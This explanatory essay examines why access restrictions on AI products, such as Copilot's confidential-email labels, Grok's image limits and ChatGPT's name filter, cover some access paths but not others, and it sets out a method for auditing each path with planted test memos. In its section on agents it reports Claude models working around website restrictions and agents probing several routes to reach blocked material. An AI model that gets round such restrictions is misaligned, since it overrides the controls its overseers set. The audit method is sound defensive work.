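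According to the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft issued its first alert on February 3, 2026. Microsoft identified the code issue and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, it dated the problem to January 21. Office 365 for IT Pros describes that as the day customers first reported the fault, but The Stack found it unclear whether the date marked the first reports or an update that broke the policy. If it marked the first reports, the fault may have begun earlier.

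Microsoft took much longer to get the patch to everyone than to write it. On February 19, it was still monitoring the rollout to the remaining affected systems. The first alert had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave administrators little reason to suspect that a confidentiality policy had failed. The problem drew wide attention only when BleepingComputer reported it about two weeks later.

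Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", a statement also carried in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Microsoft said the emails were written by the user and stored in the user's own folders in Outlook's desktop program. If so, its claim about authorised access is plausible, since people can already read their own drafts and sent messages.

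The policy was meant to keep Copilot from processing protected emails, even for the people who wrote them. A law firm might promise a client that no AI system will process the client's correspondence. If Copilot summarises a lawyer's letter to that client, the firm has broken its promise even if only the lawyer sees the summary. Microsoft conceded that Copilot was meant to exclude protected content. It also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", but Copilot wasn't following them, so this can only mean that the settings were still in place.

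Unlike in the GitHub case, the written rule covered both Copilot Chat and labelled email, but the code failed to apply it to two folders. Office 365 for IT Pros noted that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder. The site considered Drafts less important because nobody has received those messages yet, but still regarded the summaries as a breach of the policy.

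### What Microsoft's labels were never promised to cover

Microsoft also documents limits on the policy that are not caused by bugs. They exist partly because Microsoft extended the policy to one product or type of content at a time. Microsoft (2024) announced it in November 2024 for documents in Copilot's business chat. The policy launched there in March 2025 and reached the Office apps in preview that May, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025). Microsoft (2025) then announced a June preview for email, but only for messages sent on or after January 1, 2025.

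Microsoft Purview's data loss prevention (DLP) policy for Copilot at first covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. Asböck (2026), in *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations*, explains that the policy did not block Copilot from labelled files on a user's own device. Moving a file from OneDrive to a laptop would lift the restriction, even if the file, label, app and assistant stayed the same.

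A Microsoft service called AugLoop looked up each file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, according to the Microsoft notice in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). The policies therefore missed files stored on a laptop, which have no such address. Microsoft changed the Office apps to send the label to AugLoop directly, so it no longer matters where a file is stored. It expected to finish the rollout by the end of June 2026, and administrators would not have to rewrite their policies.

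The table combines the limits that Microsoft documented in April 2026 with that later change.

| Content or feature | Does the DLP policy apply to Copilot's use of it? |
|---|---|
| Labelled email sent since January 1, 2025 | Yes |
| Labelled email sent before that date | No |
| Calendar invitations | No |
| Labelled Office file in SharePoint or OneDrive | Yes |
| Labelled Office file on a user's device | Yes, after the 2026 rollout |
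| Labelled file summarised by Channel Agent in Teams | No |

Channel Agent, in the last row, answers questions in a shared channel of Teams, Microsoft's workplace messaging product. Microsoft says the agent checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it may summarise a document in front of colleagues who are not allowed to open it. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk, and administrators can turn the agent off. This documented behaviour can still show text to people who aren't allowed to see it, which Microsoft says the CW1226324 fault did not do.

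Copilot does not recognise labels on Teams meetings and chats, as Microsoft confirmed again in June 2026. An answer based on the chat of a meeting labelled confidential won't display the label, and a new document made from that answer can't inherit it.

An organisation can also have Copilot refuse a prompt that contains, for example, a credit card number. The check reads only what the user types, so it won't find the same number in a file uploaded with the prompt.

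Microsoft also has an older label setting that is easy to confuse with the DLP policy. Introduced in June 2024, it stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending a labelled item's content to Microsoft for analysis, which also keeps the content from Copilot in those apps (Microsoft, 2024). But Practical 365 reported that Microsoft 365 Chat could still find documents its writer believed were blocked. According to Microsoft's documentation, the content remained available to Copilot elsewhere, including in Teams and in chat in a browser. Copilot, working as documented, could therefore refuse to summarise a document in Word but summarise it in a browser.

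*Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quoted a later version of this documentation when discussing CW1226324, although the fault concerned the DLP policy. The confusion matters because an organisation that had used only the older setting could see a labelled document's contents in Copilot Chat without any bug, and waiting for Microsoft's patch would not have helped.

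In 2026, Microsoft widened the older setting, which had blocked only some of its *connected experiences*, online services that analyse content. The setting now stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending labelled files to any of these services, according to Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to block all connected experiences that analyze content* (2026). The description covers files in those three apps but does not mention Teams or browser chat.

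Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) notes that the setting for blocking more services also disables text predictions, suggested replies and, in the classic version of Outlook, a check for possible data loss prevention (DLP) violations. A setting meant to protect confidential text can thus turn off another protection. Administrators may also overlook the setting because they can find and change it only through PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool.

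Copilot Cowork, a newer part of Microsoft 365 Copilot, carries out long tasks across several apps. Microsoft documents its security features separately because its behaviour and supported features can differ from those of the rest of Copilot, so an administrator can't assume that a rule for Copilot also covers Cowork.

### Grok's separate entrances

On GitHub and in Microsoft 365, the rules protected files. In January 2026, the social network X tried to restrict the ability of Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. In every case a person was using Grok, so the gap was between different ways of accessing it rather than between people and AI systems.

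X users could ask Grok's public account for an image, and the account would post it publicly in reply. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh studied the images the account posted over 24 hours and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. Oh's count covered only the account's public posts, not images people made privately through other ways of using Grok.

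On January 9, Grok's account on X began telling users that image generation and editing were limited to paying subscribers. The limit affected only public replies to free users, according to TechSpot (2026), although Nolan reported that the vast majority of users could no longer access the feature. Free users could still edit images elsewhere on X's website and in its app. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that Grok's standalone app also still made images without a subscription.

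The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Nolan that the change made no "meaningful limitations to the model itself". X had restricted who could use one way of reaching the model, and subscribers could still make the images that way.

X announced a second restriction on January 14. It barred "the Grok account" from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X would also block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal, both through the account and in the version of Grok built into X. X did not mention the standalone Grok website in its statement, Matthews (2026) noted in The Washington Times.

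Over the following day or so, testers found gaps both inside and outside X. The Washington Times found that free users could still edit images with a button on X, although X had said only subscribers could. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, told Wired that Grok's own website could produce nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot". According to LBC, Guardian reporters found that Grok Imagine, the standalone image tool, still undressed women in photographs when asked.

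Bouchaud's comparison is the clearest evidence that the restriction depended on how people accessed Grok. But The Verge tested Grok in Britain, where X had said it would block such images, and could still make some on X itself with free accounts, although Grok refused other requests. The standalone site seems to have lacked the restriction, while X had one that did not work reliably.

| Entrance | After January 9 | After January 14 |
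|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Closed to free users | X announces a ban on such edits for all users |
| Other image tools on X | Open to free users | Testers can still make such images |
| Standalone app and website | App open without a subscription | Testers can still make such images |
| API | No published test | No published test |

Later tests suggest that the public account had changed most. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts after the January restrictions. The public account no longer produced as many sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them when the reporters asked. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it did so even after they warned that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated. A count like Oh's would have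 shown a large improvement but missed the images that the chatbot made in private.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports on a further test by The Verge. Grok appeared less likely than before to undress women, but it still undressed a male reporter in photographs of himself. It did this for free in the Grok app, on X and on the standalone website. Since the result was the same in all three places, the gap was probably in whom the safeguard protected rather than where xAI had applied it.

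It is unknown whether the January restrictions applied to xAI's API, because the evidence is poor. Preecha, in *Grok Imagine no restrictions*, writes that Grok Imagine ended its free tier on March 19, 2026, and that the API gave developers the "most flexible access". But the post promotes a product for working with APIs and reports no controlled comparison, and "flexible" could refer to technical options rather than weaker safeguards.

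### ChatGPT's name filter

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names, such as David Mayer. Ars Technica tested the names and traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before ChatGPT returned it. The names didn't trigger the error in OpenAI's API or in its Playground, a website where developers try out models.

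Willison (2024) likewise wrote that the API was "entirely unaffected". His post links to the Ars Technica article, so he may not have tested this independently. He noted that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had invented damaging stories about him in 2023.

The filter ran after the model had written its answer, so the model could still produce the names. Any program that used the API could pass them on to its users, along with anything the model made up about those people. The filter may have kept OpenAI's own app from repeating a false story about Hood, but it did not protect him in apps built by other companies.

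Adding the filter to the API would have closed that gap, but it could have broken other companies' software. David Mayer is a common name, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI fixed the error. In the API, the same mistake could have stopped a payroll program or a library catalogue whenever it processed an employee or author with that name.

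## Why fixes stop at the human interface

The risk of breaking other companies' software would be a sensible reason to keep a name filter out of an API, but that is a guess about OpenAI's thinking. Most explanations of parity gaps are guesses, because companies seldom publish how they chose a fix. Security patches are better documented. In open-source software, anyone can read the faulty code and each dated repair, so researchers can count how often a first fix missed something and look for reasons. A takedown is closely comparable to a first patch that closed one route to a flaw but left another open.

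### Reported on the screen, checked on the screen

People complain about what they see, such as a search result, a picture in a public reply or a name in a chat window. An engineer can hide it without checking what else reads the same data.

Vulnerability reports have the same weakness, because they often name a single attack path. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) started from 25,113 recorded flaws in open-source software and examined by hand the 1,646 whose records listed more than one patch. In 30 of these, the patches covered different places in the same version of a program. They attribute this partly to such reports, since the vendor patches the named path first and discovers the others later. They also give a harmless reason, which is that some developers deliberately split one repair into small pieces.

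Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, looked at 26 faulty repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some developers had treated the symptoms of a crash and missed its cause. Others understood the cause but overlooked similar code nearby. One repair corrected a problem in several of the kernel's file systems but not in another, tmpfs.

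For AI products, this explanation is an inference. It fits Grok well, because its public replies were the most visible source of sexualised images and X restricted those first. It fits Microsoft less well, because Lasso's report to the company named Copilot as well as Bing's cache, yet the path through Copilot stayed open.

The second explanation is that people check a fix through the interface where they noticed the problem. Two cases partly document this. A publisher took Common Crawl's search result as proof of removal, and GitHub's suggested test for excluded files covers only features that obey the exclusion. Both are checks for customers and outsiders, and nobody has published what the companies' own engineers tested before release.

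A fix can be incomplete for a long time before anyone notices. Most of the Linux errors took between 50 and 200 days to discover, and a mistake in one repair lasted 1,564 days. Developers were usually much faster in Qi and colleagues' larger sample. Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which they give an interval, developers finished 336 within a day of the first patch, and only 37 took more than 30 days. The samples probably differ because of how the researchers found them. Liu and colleagues searched for flaws whose public descriptions contained words such as "incomplete", and their 26 cases involve 52 catalogue entries. Their search would probably miss a mistake corrected within hours, because it is unlikely to get its own entry.

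Software also did poorly at spotting unfinished repairs. Qi and colleagues tested seven machine-learning detectors on code from before and after the final patch, and none reached 50% accuracy. Labeling every sample vulnerable would have been 57% accurate. The researchers left out large language models, whose training data might have included the answers, so the result is little evidence of what current AI systems could do.

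Inexperience rarely explains why a first patch introduces a new vulnerability. In almost all such cases, the patch's writer was highly experienced, typically a founder, core developer or early collaborator on the project.

### One restriction, several teams

In 1968 Conway argued that organisations design systems whose structure copies their lines of communication. Software engineers call this Conway's law. If it holds, a company with separate teams for its document store, search index and assistant will tend to build three products that check permissions differently.

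Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies that bear on the hypothesis. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70% supported it strongly, 22% partly and 8% not at all. Among descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, which were mostly software projects, 56% did not support it. The hypothesis is therefore a better guide to firms such as Microsoft than to groups of volunteers.

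Mirroring means that the links in two networks, one technical and one organisational, fall in the same places. In the technical network, two tasks are linked if a change to one may require a change to the other. In the organisational network, people are linked if they communicate, work in the same place or share an employer. Mirroring can arise without anyone planning it, because people form ties where recurring problems require them.

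That last point suggests how a parity gap escapes attention. Suppose Alice runs a company's document store, Bob runs the index built from it, and Carol runs the assistant that searches the index. If Alice changes the file format, Bob's indexing fails, so Alice and Bob learn to talk to each other. If Alice revokes a user's permission, Carol's assistant keeps working, perhaps still answering from documents the user can no longer open. Alice's and Carol's work is linked, but neglecting the link produces no error message, so they may never start talking about it.

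New products make this worse. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak cite Henderson and Clark's 1990 finding that leading makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits on chips, stumbled when an innovation changed how the parts of their product fitted together. They explain that designs reflect the organisations behind them, and organisations are slow to change. An AI assistant changes the arrangement of parts in a similar way when it connects a search index to a chat window that the index's builders may never have planned for. Colfer and Baldwin recommend that people in fast-changing industries know about more of the system than the part they operate.

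We mostly have to infer how much of this happened in the actual cases. GitHub, Bing and Copilot are documented as separate products with one owner, but there is no public account of who spoke to whom. If the teams weren't in contact, sharing an employer wasn't enough to connect them. GitHub's exclusion rules fit the theory better, since each client has to apply them itself.

Exposure of sensitive information, the type of flaw most like a parity gap, also seems to need more than one repair. Qi and colleagues found that it ranks second among flaws fixed with multiple patches but ninth among those fixed with a single patch. They suggest that developers have to tighten access control and also change how the program handles the data, often in different modules.

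When the owners are separate companies, the delay is easier to document. Beer (2022), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described a flaw in software for Mali graphics chips that the supplier had already fixed, but the fix had not reached phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo, or Google's own Pixel. The largest group in Qi and colleagues' study was the 830 records of repairs that had to cross into other versions or projects. Of the 753 with a recorded interval, 60 took more than 30 days. None of the 23 repairs confined to a single version took that long, though at the same rate only about two would have.

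Open projects may not need these ties. *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025), a study of 50 systems, proposes that established interfaces in such projects filter what contributors can add, and so provide the constraint that managers provide in firms. On that view, Alice and Carol wouldn't need to talk if every request had to pass through an interface that checked permissions. The mechanism is the study's interpretation of its data, and nobody seems to have tested it on access control.

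### Speed, severity and cost

GitHub's delay in applying content exclusion to its command-line tool documents that features can run ahead of their controls. It doesn't document why.

In a related case, Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had made its Claude Fable 5 model give weaker answers to certain requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it decided to make the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, and that it had chosen invisible ones to ship quickly. It called this "the wrong tradeoff". Fable 5 did have a safeguard at launch, so the case shows that a deadline affected the kind of safeguard Anthropic chose, not that it led the company to ship a feature without one.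 Under the revised approach, flagged requests would visibly switch to another model, but for the first few days requests on the API would only return a reason for the refusal.

Security teams face the same pressure. Stone (2023) wrote in *The ups and downs of 0-days* that protecting users quickly and fixing a flaw comprehensively "can at times be in tension", and listed staffing, incentives and release schedules among the areas needing investment. One compromise is to block the obvious route first and repair the cause later. The developers of Chamilo, a learning platform, did this after finding a flaw that let attackers upload dangerous files. They blocked direct access to the upload folder and told browsers to treat risky files more strictly. Sixteen days later, they changed the program to filter uploads.

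Bing's removal of the cached link resembles a workaround, and there is no record of a formal fix following it. Qi and colleagues found a workaround combined with a formal fix in only 16 of 1,646 records. That count may not show how rare the pattern is, because the study covered only records with several patches, and a workaround that nobody followed up might leave just one.

A simpler explanation is that Microsoft had little reason to fix the fault thoroughly because it considered it minor. Microsoft rated it "low severity", though Lasso's account is the only source for that rating. Google's counts of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before a patch is available, identify those that were variants of flaws already reported. These counts suggest that what a fix leaves behind can matter a great deal.

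| Period | Exploited zero-days closely related to earlier flaws |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 25% |
| First half of 2022 | At least nine, about half |
| All of 2022 | 17 of 41, or 41% |

The 2020 figure comes from Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). The half-year figure comes from Stone (2022), who judged that more comprehensive patching and testing could have prevented at least half of that period's zero-days. Four of them were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021. Google's review of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counts 90 zero-days but doesn't include the number of variants.

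These figures are shares of exploited flaws. The share of fixes that fail is much lower. Qi and colleagues classed 641 of their 25,113 flaws, or 2.6%, as having an incomplete first fix, while an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues put the figure at 12% of security fixes. The 2.6% figure is probably an undercount, because it depends on the later patch appearing in the same record, and Liu and colleagues found that such records often omit it. Even at 12%, variants would be more common among exploited flaws than incomplete fixes are among repairs. Attackers look near old flaws because part of the work is already done, so a fault can look minor when it is rated and become serious once someone looks for what remains.

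The effort of deleting material is a well-documented motive in Common Crawl's dispute with publishers, but it doesn't explain Microsoft's case well. Microsoft already had a tool for removing single pages from Bing's cache, and deleting the pages of some 20,000 known repositories would have taken far less work than rewriting an archive of the web.

Extra copies also take a lot of work to keep consistent. ImageMagick, an image-editing program, has three maintained versions, and about one in three of its recorded security fixes needed several patches, compared with about one in eighteen for Linux. Every cache, index and derived dataset adds similar upkeep, and the organisation that pays for it is often not the one that wanted the restriction.

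### Disagreement about what was promised

Sometimes an organisation believes it has done what it promised. Common Crawl took removal to mean leaving pages out of its tools and later crawls, while publishers expected it to delete the articles. Microsoft defended Copilot's summaries of confidential emails by saying that nobody saw anything they weren't authorised to see, but its customers had bought a rule that limited what Copilot could process.

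Both disagreements are on record, but the organisations explained their understanding after somebody complained. It is therefore hard to tell whether the misunderstanding caused the gap or whether they used it later as a defence.

An exchange in Qi and colleagues' study shows how such a difference can be sincere. A user reported that the public record for one flaw linked to the wrong patch. The vendor supplied what was probably the right one, but when asked whether to correct the record, replied, "Whatever. I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping." The vendor had promised a working program and delivered it. Someone who relied on the record to repair an older copy would have applied an unrelated patch.

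### When the difference is deliberate

All these explanations assume that something went wrong, but an organisation may want people and AI systems to have different access. A hospital can let doctors read patient notes and bar its AI assistant from them. A library can keep a withdrawn book in its vault for historians and remove it from the catalogue. Equal access would defeat the purpose in both cases, and a test that treated every difference as a fault would wrongly flag both.

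The objection is right, but it is stronger when an assistant can reach something that a person can't. That difference may exist because nobody did anything, so it needs more evidence of intent than a barrier that stops only the assistant, which somebody usually had to build.

Three things together are good evidence of a decision:

- **A stated rule.** The organisation has written down which paths the restriction covers, and did so before anyone complained.
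- **An owner.** A named person or team can change the rule and has to answer for it.
- **A disclosed exception.** The people who rely on the restriction can find out where it doesn't apply, in the place where they would look.

The dates matter because an organisation can call any oversight "by design" if it writes the rule afterwards. The table applies the test to cases where the public record is good enough. It lists the responsible organisation as the owner because none of the organisations has named a team.

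| Difference | Stated rule | Owner | Disclosed exception | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's chat can't use excluded files that programmers can open | Yes | The customer that sets the exclusion | Yes | Decision |
| GitHub's agents can read excluded files | Yes | GitHub | Yes, but one page left out some of the agents | Decision to ship without the control |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised labelled emails | The rule forbade it | Microsoft | No | Oversight |
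| Common Crawl's files keep pages that its search tool doesn't show | Explained publicly in November 2025 | Common Crawl | Not in the search result | Decision, poorly disclosed |
| Copilot read Bing's copies of withdrawn pages | None known | Microsoft | No | Probably an oversight, then tolerated |
| Fable 5 weakened some answers | Yes, in the document published with the model | Anthropic | Not in the answers | Decision, poorly disclosed |

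The Bing case is the hardest to classify as an oversight or a decision. Microsoft may not have foreseen that Copilot would repeat withdrawn code. But once Lasso had reported the problem and Microsoft had called the caching acceptable, leaving the gap open became a decision, even though customers still had no written rule to consult.

A decision can pass the test and still be a bad one. GitHub disclosed that its agents ignored the exclusion list, but that didn't make a company with passwords in an excluded file any safer. Disclosure can also do harm, because an attacker can use a list of exceptions to decide where to look. Anthropic's first argument for hidden safeguards was partly based on this kind of concern. An organisation can reduce the risk by giving details only to affected customers, but if it tells nobody, outsiders can't distinguish its policy from its mistakes.

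### What agents change

Google's counts describe attackers, who have the skill and motive to look for a second way in. Few people blocked from a salary memo or a news article were that determined. Most gave up, so a fix that blocked access only through the human interface often worked well enough.

An agent that is blocked when using one tool may try another to finish its task. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had often worked around restrictions on websites instead of stopping.

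A simple calculation shows why persistence matters. Suppose that each path to a resource has a 5% chance of having been left open by mistake. Someone who tries one path gets in 5% of the time. An agent that tries ten gets in with probability:

> 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

This assumes the paths fail independently. If several share an enforcement point, they will tend to fail together, and the figure will be lower. Nobody has measured the true rate, but adding paths or attempts can only raise the chance that one of them works.

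Agents also make it harder to know which paths exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude might have reached the open internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident beyond the three already disclosed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further incident as serious.

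This well-resourced AI company was examining its own systems and had the logs, but its first list of agents that could reach the internet was incomplete. A typical employer with a few purchased assistants has fewer agents to track but may not have the logs.

Delegation could complicate this further, because an agent can hand part of a task to another agent that may have different tools and permissions. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes extending Conway's law to treat delegation among agents, along with communication among people, as an influence on the structure of software. The idea is still untested. If it is right, access to a file will depend partly on connections that no team planned.

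## How to test a restriction on every path

Documentation won't reveal connections that no team planned, but an organisation can look for them by experiment. It plants a document that matters to nobody, restricts it, and tries to get it back by every route it can list. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write the restriction as a statement that a test could prove false.
2. List the access paths.
3. Plant test documents whose contents exist nowhere else, and confirm that each path can find them.
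4. Restrict one document and leave a near-identical twin unrestricted.
5. On every path, ask for the restricted document, the twin, and a document that never existed.
6. Score full text, partial text and metadata separately.
7. Repeat the questions often enough to trust a clean result, and run the audit again later.

### A statement that can fail

No test could prove "salary information is confidential" false, because the sentence doesn't name the people it shuts out or the time by which it does so. The hypothetical company with the salary memo could write this instead:

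> Starting 24 hours after an administrator removes a person from a memo's access list, that person cannot obtain the memo's text, facts or title through any program the company licenses.

If an assistant gives the clerk a correct figure from the memo at hour 25, the statement is false. A correct figure at hour 3 doesn't break the rule, but the auditor should still record it because it helps measure the stale-permission window.

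The statement is demanding because it covers "any program the company licenses". If it named only Copilot, the rule could hold while three other assistants revealed the memo. A company that doesn't mind people knowing that a memo exists should remove the word "title" from the statement before the test, because a company that narrows the rule after seeing the results can pass any audit.

### Listing the paths

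Each path is a combination of a client, an identity, an interface and a copy of the resource, so the list of paths will be longer than the company's list of AI products. For example, an assistant that answers from an index in a chat window and reads the live file in a word processor counts as two paths.

The document store's access logs show which programs have read its files. They don't show programs that read a copy elsewhere, and an agent in an employee's browser appears in them as the employee. App consents are the permissions that employees and administrators have given to outside programs, including programs nobody has used yet. Each AI product has a list of its connectors. Many companies also keep records of data flows to comply with privacy law, and these may mention a nightly export that the people running the assistants don't know about.

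Comparing two of these sources gives a rough estimate of how many paths are missing from both. Suppose the logs show 12 paths and the consents show 10, with 8 in common. The logs include 8 of the 10 paths in the consents, or 80%. If they include 80% of all paths, there are 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 in total. The combined list has 14, so about one is missing. This assumes that a path in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. In practice a busy program is likely to appear in both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

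Microsoft sorts an organisation's AI apps into three groups that make a useful checklist: its own Copilots, business products connected to the organisation (such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise), and anything else that shows up in employees' browsing, such as consumer ChatGPT. A control that works in one group may not work in another. In *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT*, calebamcdowell warns that Microsoft's Purview can stop Copilot from using a labelled file, but only keeps records for connected products from other companies.

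The auditor also needs test accounts for different kinds of user. When several people share a conversation with an assistant, the access lists have to admit all of them, according to *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025). One test should therefore use a shared channel where one member has lost access. For *Beyond the Scope* (2025), researchers created accounts for different roles in seven workplace applications, which had 4,523 API functions in total. They skipped unnecessary tests and finished in about four hours, at an average of 12 seconds per function. API paths are therefore fairly quick to test, while paths through a screen take longer.

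Some test cases can't be run on every path. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested a system that checks AI agents' actions against one policy at four places: in the agent's own code, in front of its tools, on its network connection, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each action. Of 1,540 cases that the policy service could judge, 1,188 could not be tested through the hook, mostly because of how the test software was configured. Shaw reported these cases as "not expressible" instead of counting them as passes. An audit of a restriction needs a similar category for paths that the auditor couldn't test.

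### Test documents and controls

A real salary memo would make a poor test document because a leak would do harm, and a correct answer might come from another file that repeats the same figures.

*ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds of planted text: random characters, rare words and false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west. Random characters are almost impossible to guess, but an assistant that summarises a document will probably leave them out, and it might correct a well-known falsehood. An invented fact about an invented thing avoids both problems.

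Invented names also reduce false alarms. In *SentinelRAG*, Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted passages about fictitious entities, such as a drug called Xylophine-9, so that the owner of a document collection could recognise a stolen copy. When they put their questions to systems without the passages, at most 1% of the answers matched the planted facts, compared with up to 29% for a rival method that invents links between real entities.

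The company could plant two memos about imaginary offices, each with its own random reference code. One sets the allowance for staff who move to Ostrel House at £1,340, and the other sets it at £1,275 for Pellow House. The auditor restricts the Ostrel memo and leaves the Pellow memo open for comparison, then asks about both offices and about Venmark House, which has no memo.

| Ostrel House (restricted) | Pellow House (twin) | Venmark House (no memo) | Meaning |
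|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £1,275 | Nothing | The restriction held in this run |
| £1,340 | £1,275 | Nothing | The restriction failed on this path |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No result, because the path may not be working |
| £1,000 | £1,275 | £1,000 | The assistant invents figures, and the Ostrel memo did not leak |

The twin helps testers avoid mistaking a broken path for a secure one. If the connector is down, the assistant will find neither memo, and without the twin, its failure to find the restricted memo would look like success. *Protection Is Not One Event* gives an example from research on reconstructing documents from their embeddings. Before any protection was in place, an attack on clinical notes scored only 0.009 on a 0-to-1 scale of text overlap, because the attacking software handled medical language poorly. A low score after protection was added would therefore not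 have shown whether the protection worked.

The question about a missing document tests whether an assistant invents content, as ChatGPT did when it produced hypothetical code for a repository it couldn't read. Using a different amount in each memo also helps show where an answer came from. If an assistant answers £1,275 for Ostrel House, it has probably taken the figure from the twin.

The auditor should also ask about the Ostrel memo before restricting it, since the index might have picked up only the twin. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a method in which auditors plant documents in accounts they control, write matching questions, and check that the system retrieves the documents. After the restriction, an account with permission should still get the answer. Otherwise the company may have blocked everyone, including the people who need the memo.

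Planted documents can interfere with real work, especially in a small collection. When Kwok and colleagues added 50 of their passages to a collection of 1,000 documents, the search results changed for about 10% of ordinary questions. A few clearly marked memos should interfere less. Deleting them after the audit also tests whether deletion works.

### Asking the questions

The auditor should test every path with the same question, using the interface that people or agents actually use. Testing a model through its API is easier than testing it through a chat window, but the results may differ.

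In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared APIs with chatbot interfaces for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They turned off memory and, where possible, tools, and opened a fresh browser for each trial and a new chat for each question. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so that an update between the two tests could not explain a difference. They ran every question five times. The APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average and gave more consistent results across runs. Adding the chat products' likely hidden instructions to the API requests did not close the accuracy gap.

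Most of this method suits an access audit, but the auditor should leave the tools on. Wang and colleagues turned them off because a web search could change an answer. In an access audit, the search or connector may be what gives the AI system access to the restricted resource.

The difference between interfaces isn't always in the same direction. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more flattery and undue agreement in the chat interface for three of four models, but for DeepSeek, one measure was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the chat interface. These studies show that an auditor can't test the API and assume that the chat interface will behave the same way, though they measured accuracy and behaviour rather than how often either interface leaks restricted documents.

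The auditor should use new conversations so that earlier answers don't affect the result, but should also return to an old one, because it may still have permissions that a new one lacks. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers granted AI agents permissions, revoked them, and repeated the same requests to see whether the agents now failed. They found that when a user of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the user's files, started a new task and then restarted an old one, the old task still had permission to delete files, although a warning on the screen had suggested otherwise.

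An auditor may need to ask more than one question per conversation. *Protection Is Not One Event* tested a filter that removed copied phrases from an assistant's answers. An attacker who could adapt each question to the previous reply recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three. An employee is unlikely to be that methodical, but an agent trying to finish a task might be, so the auditor should allow at least two follow-up questions.

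The auditor should also vary the wording. Shaw generated 1,360 cases by computer and found a fault that the hand-written cases had missed. For certain unusual inputs, one of the four checkpoints never queried the policy service, and under some settings it did not stop the action. Otherwise the checkpoints gave matching results in all 1,865 comparisons. Shaw both built and tested the system, so an outsider might find more faults.

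### Scoring what comes back

Software tests often compare a program's output with one correct answer, but an agent's task seldom has one, as *AgentAssay* (2026) explains. Testers can instead check for properties that every answer should have, however it is worded. In this audit, no answer the clerk gets from a chat window, an API or an agent should contain information from the Ostrel memo.

The auditor can give each answer one of these scores:

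- **Full text.** The answer reproduces the memo.
- **Partial text.** The answer contains a passage or a fact, such as £1,340.
- **Metadata.** The answer reveals the title, location or existence of the memo.
- **Invented.** The answer gives details that aren't in the memo.
- **Withheld.** The answer contains nothing from the memo, and the twin shows that the path works.
- **No result.** The path failed or could not carry the question.

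A single leak score would hide important differences between kinds of leaks. The filter in *Protection Is Not One Event* reduced word-for-word copying to zero but still let almost half the hidden facts through. An auditor who scored only copied text would have judged the filter a complete success.

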